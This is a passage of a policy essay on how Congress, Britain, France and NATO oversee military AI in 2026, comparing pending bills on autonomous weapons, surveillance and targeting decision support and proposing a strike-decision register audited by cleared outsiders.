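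Office of Sen. Slotkin's *AI Guardrails Act* (2026), a one-page summary, presents all three as prohibitions, but the defence secretary could waive the one on weapons for a year at a time. He would have to certify that extraordinary circumstances required it and that the weapon's error rate was no worse than that of trained people doing the same job. Congress would have to be notified within five days. Requiring a measured comparison with human operators is a good idea, because both Amodei and the Pentagon have lacked that kind of evidence. A press release, Office of Sen. Slotkin's *Slotkin Legislation Puts Common-sense Guardrails on DOD AI Use Around Lethal Force* (2026), describes a ban on autonomous weapons killing "without human authorization", but the bill uses the looser standard of appropriate judgement. A critic quoted by Responsible Statecraft, a foreign policy magazine, had reason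 to call it misleading to say that such legislation would "prohibit" military AI.

NOTUS's *Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon’s Use of AI* reported that Slotkin expected the Senate committee to put her text into its defence bill, but the committee largely followed a bill by Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, the U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*. This bill borrows some of Slotkin's wording on surveillance and mentions a warrant, but exempts "activities conducted in accordance with applicable provisions of law". Buying location records is generally lawful now, so the exemption could leave the ban with little effect. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) described the committee's draft as a ban on using AI to monitor or profile people in the country. That description overstates the restriction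 if the draft keeps the Coons–Reed exemption.

On weapons, the Coons–Reed bill requires realistic testing, legal reviews and a way for operators to shut a system down. Its approval process looks weaker than the present one, in which three senior officials must agree at each stage. The under secretary for research and engineering, currently Michael, would decide alone before development and would only have to consult the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs before fielding. An approval would last three years and cover any "substantially similar variant", a phrase the bill does not define. Extending approval in this way makes less sense for a language model than for a missile with a new casing, because a new version of a model can behave quite differently from the last one. The bill does require further testing after changes.

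The bill also exempts a weapon that no human continuously monitors if the secretary finds it safer than supervised alternatives, tells the defence committees, and receives no objection from any of them within 30 days. This would let a single committee block the exemption, a faster check than any Congress has now. That power may be unconstitutional, because in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) the Supreme Court struck down a law that let one chamber overrule the executive without passing a new statute.

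Other proposals have more detailed provisions on decision support, where most of the current risk lies. The *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (Office of Sen. Gillibrand, 2026) would require a senior official's written approval for lethal targeting, which it classifies as a "high-consequence" use. Senator Adam Schiff's *HALO Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026) would require rules on who is accountable for weapon systems that use AI to recommend targets. It would also protect whistleblowers, according to The Debrief's *We Must Act Now*. In the House, two Democrats and a Republican proposed that, for the first five years, commanders check AI-generated targets against a source that doesn't use AI, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026).

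| Sponsors | Introduced | Would it cover a model that proposes targets to an officer? |
|---|---|---|
| Slotkin | 17 March | Mostly no |
| Gillibrand | 2 June | Yes, with written approval and realistic tests |
| Schiff | June | Yes, if the model is part of a weapon system |
| Coons and Reed | 8 June | Unclear, because systems that are not weapons are exempt |
| Beyer, Barrett and Jacobs | July | Yes, with a check against a non-AI source |

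The House proposal is the most practical of these for an officer with a target list, but the check would confirm a mistake if the non-AI source were also wrong, for example if an old database still showed a school as a barracks.

None of this is law yet. The Senate committee approved its defence bill by 18 votes to 9 in June, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026). MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* reported that a Senate vote to begin debate failed 50 to 46 on 14 July because Democrats objected to the Iran war and the bill's cost, and that the House passed its own version 219 to 206 on 22 July. On 3 December the Senate majority leader, John Thune, began the procedure for a large spending bill that may include a compromise version of the defence bill. Richman's *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote on Megabill That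 Includes NDAA* (2026) reported that the text might be released that weekend and that government funding would run out on 11 December.

Incident reporting perhaps has the best chance of surviving the negotiations, since both chambers' bills include it. The Senate draft would set up reporting of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The House programme would track and fix AI problems across the department. Neither would restrict what the Pentagon may do, but an inspector or a committee could use the records to begin an inquiry.

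If the AI provisions fail, the next Congress may be more willing to pass them. Democrats have promised intense oversight of the Pentagon, including its contracts, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026). They would still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both chambers to pass a law.

### Britain, France and NATO

Britain also leaves most decisions about military AI to the defence ministry. Its 2022 policy requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that select and attack targets, a phrase about as flexible as the Pentagon's. Mandatory internal rules from 2024 make named senior officers responsible for AI in each part of the ministry. Britain has ratified the 1977 treaty that obliges it to review the legality of new weapons, whereas the United States does so as a matter of policy.

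The larger difference is in surveillance. MI5, MI6 and GCHQ generally need a minister's warrant, approved by a senior judge, to keep and search a large set of personal data that is mostly about people of no intelligence interest. This applies even to data they bought. Parliament loosened the rule in 2024 for data in which people have little expectation of privacy, but six months of a city's phone locations would hardly qualify. A judge would therefore review the project before it began, which no American law clearly requires. The rules cover those three agencies, not the armed forces in general.

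In January 2026 France's armed forces ministry announced a framework agreement with the French company Mistral to run Mistral's models on French-controlled infrastructure. A ministerial agency for military AI oversees the work. The ministry's ethics committee advised against fully autonomous lethal weapons in 2021, and the government has taken the same position. Mistral is not known to have set red lines like Anthropic's, so the limits come from the state. The arrangement gives the ministry the latitude that Hegseth wants, but French citizens who distrust the ministry cannot count on the supplier to object. European Union law adds little oversight, because the AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes.

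NATO adopted principles for responsible AI in 2021 and later created a review board to turn them into practical standards. In 2025 NATO bought a version of Maven from Palantir for its headquarters. But the board cannot forbid a member country from using a model, and each country's forces follow their national law.

In all three cases, public authorities set the limits. For weapons, they do so mainly through executive policy, as in America. Britain's data warrants are the feature most worth copying because they require outside approval before use.

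### A register, auditors and a working group

A classified register of AI-supported decisions would give American overseers specific records to inspect. For each strike, it could list the model's version, input data and recommendation, who approved the target, and how long the review took. The Senate draft would already require weapons to record how they select targets, so the register would mainly extend this requirement to decision support. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest a useful rule that classification may cover a record's content but never its existence. The Pentagon could publish the number of entries, challenges and reversals each year without naming any targets.

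Reviewers could manage the volume. American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the Iran war, and at that pace the register would grow by about 340 targets a day. If reviewers drew one in twenty at random, they would have 17 a day, which at two hours each would occupy four or five people. If one approval in a hundred rested on bad data, the sample would probably include six or seven such approvals over the 38 days, enough to reveal a recurring problem. It would miss any particular mistake 95 per cent of the time, so reviewers should also examine every strike with reported civilian deaths. The main burden on the military is that busy officers would have to complete the entries, although software could fill in most of the fields.

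Independent auditors with security clearances should read the register. They could compare it with the contract and the law, and could test the models themselves. The Pentagon normally grants such clearances and pays for such work, so it could choose friendly auditors or drop a difficult one. It would be safer for the Government Accountability Office, which audits for Congress, to hire them, because it already has cleared staff and does not answer to the defence secretary. The auditors would also need a way to act on what they found. It would be reasonable to let them suspend a model's use for one task until the deputy defence secretary overruled them in writing, with a copy to the committees. The suspension should not apply to units already in combat.

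OpenAI says the Pentagon plans a working group of AI companies, cloud providers and officials. This group would be a poor overseer because its members sell to the Pentagon or buy for it, and a company that criticised a programme might fear for its next contract. It could be a good place for engineers to share news of faults, such as a new model confusing ambulances with army trucks. The Coons–Reed bill would create a separate working group to advise on weapons reviews and write safety standards, and does not mention companies as members. The Pentagon's group could pass warnings to that one, provided suppliers can report faults without the customer's permission.

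### Slow, secret or captured

Events in 2025 and 2026 support much of the complaint that public oversight doesn't work. Congress first seriously considered rules for AI weapons while the military was using language models in a war. Secrecy makes the delay worse. Senator Ron Wyden learned from classified briefings that the National Security Agency was collecting Americans' phone records in bulk, but could only hint at it until Edward Snowden leaked the proof in 2013. Overseers can also grow close to the people they oversee. Legislators want defence jobs in their districts, and the president can replace an inspector who becomes inconvenient.

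A company's veto is even less accountable than public oversight, though a developer who sees all this may conclude that only its own red line will hold. Nobody elected Anthropic's managers, no law makes them publish their reasons, and Google dropped its weapons pledge without asking anyone outside the company. A developer on a closed network also sees less than any of the public bodies. An inspector general can read the targeting records from Minab, while Amodei had to take the military's word.

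The reply is strong against a company that wants to supervise operations, but weaker against one that only declines to sell for two stated uses, because that company does not need to see secret records. The reply also depends on the public bodies being in working order. A testing office with half its staff and a privacy board without a quorum have better democratic credentials than Anthropic, but those credentials do not help them find a faulty model.
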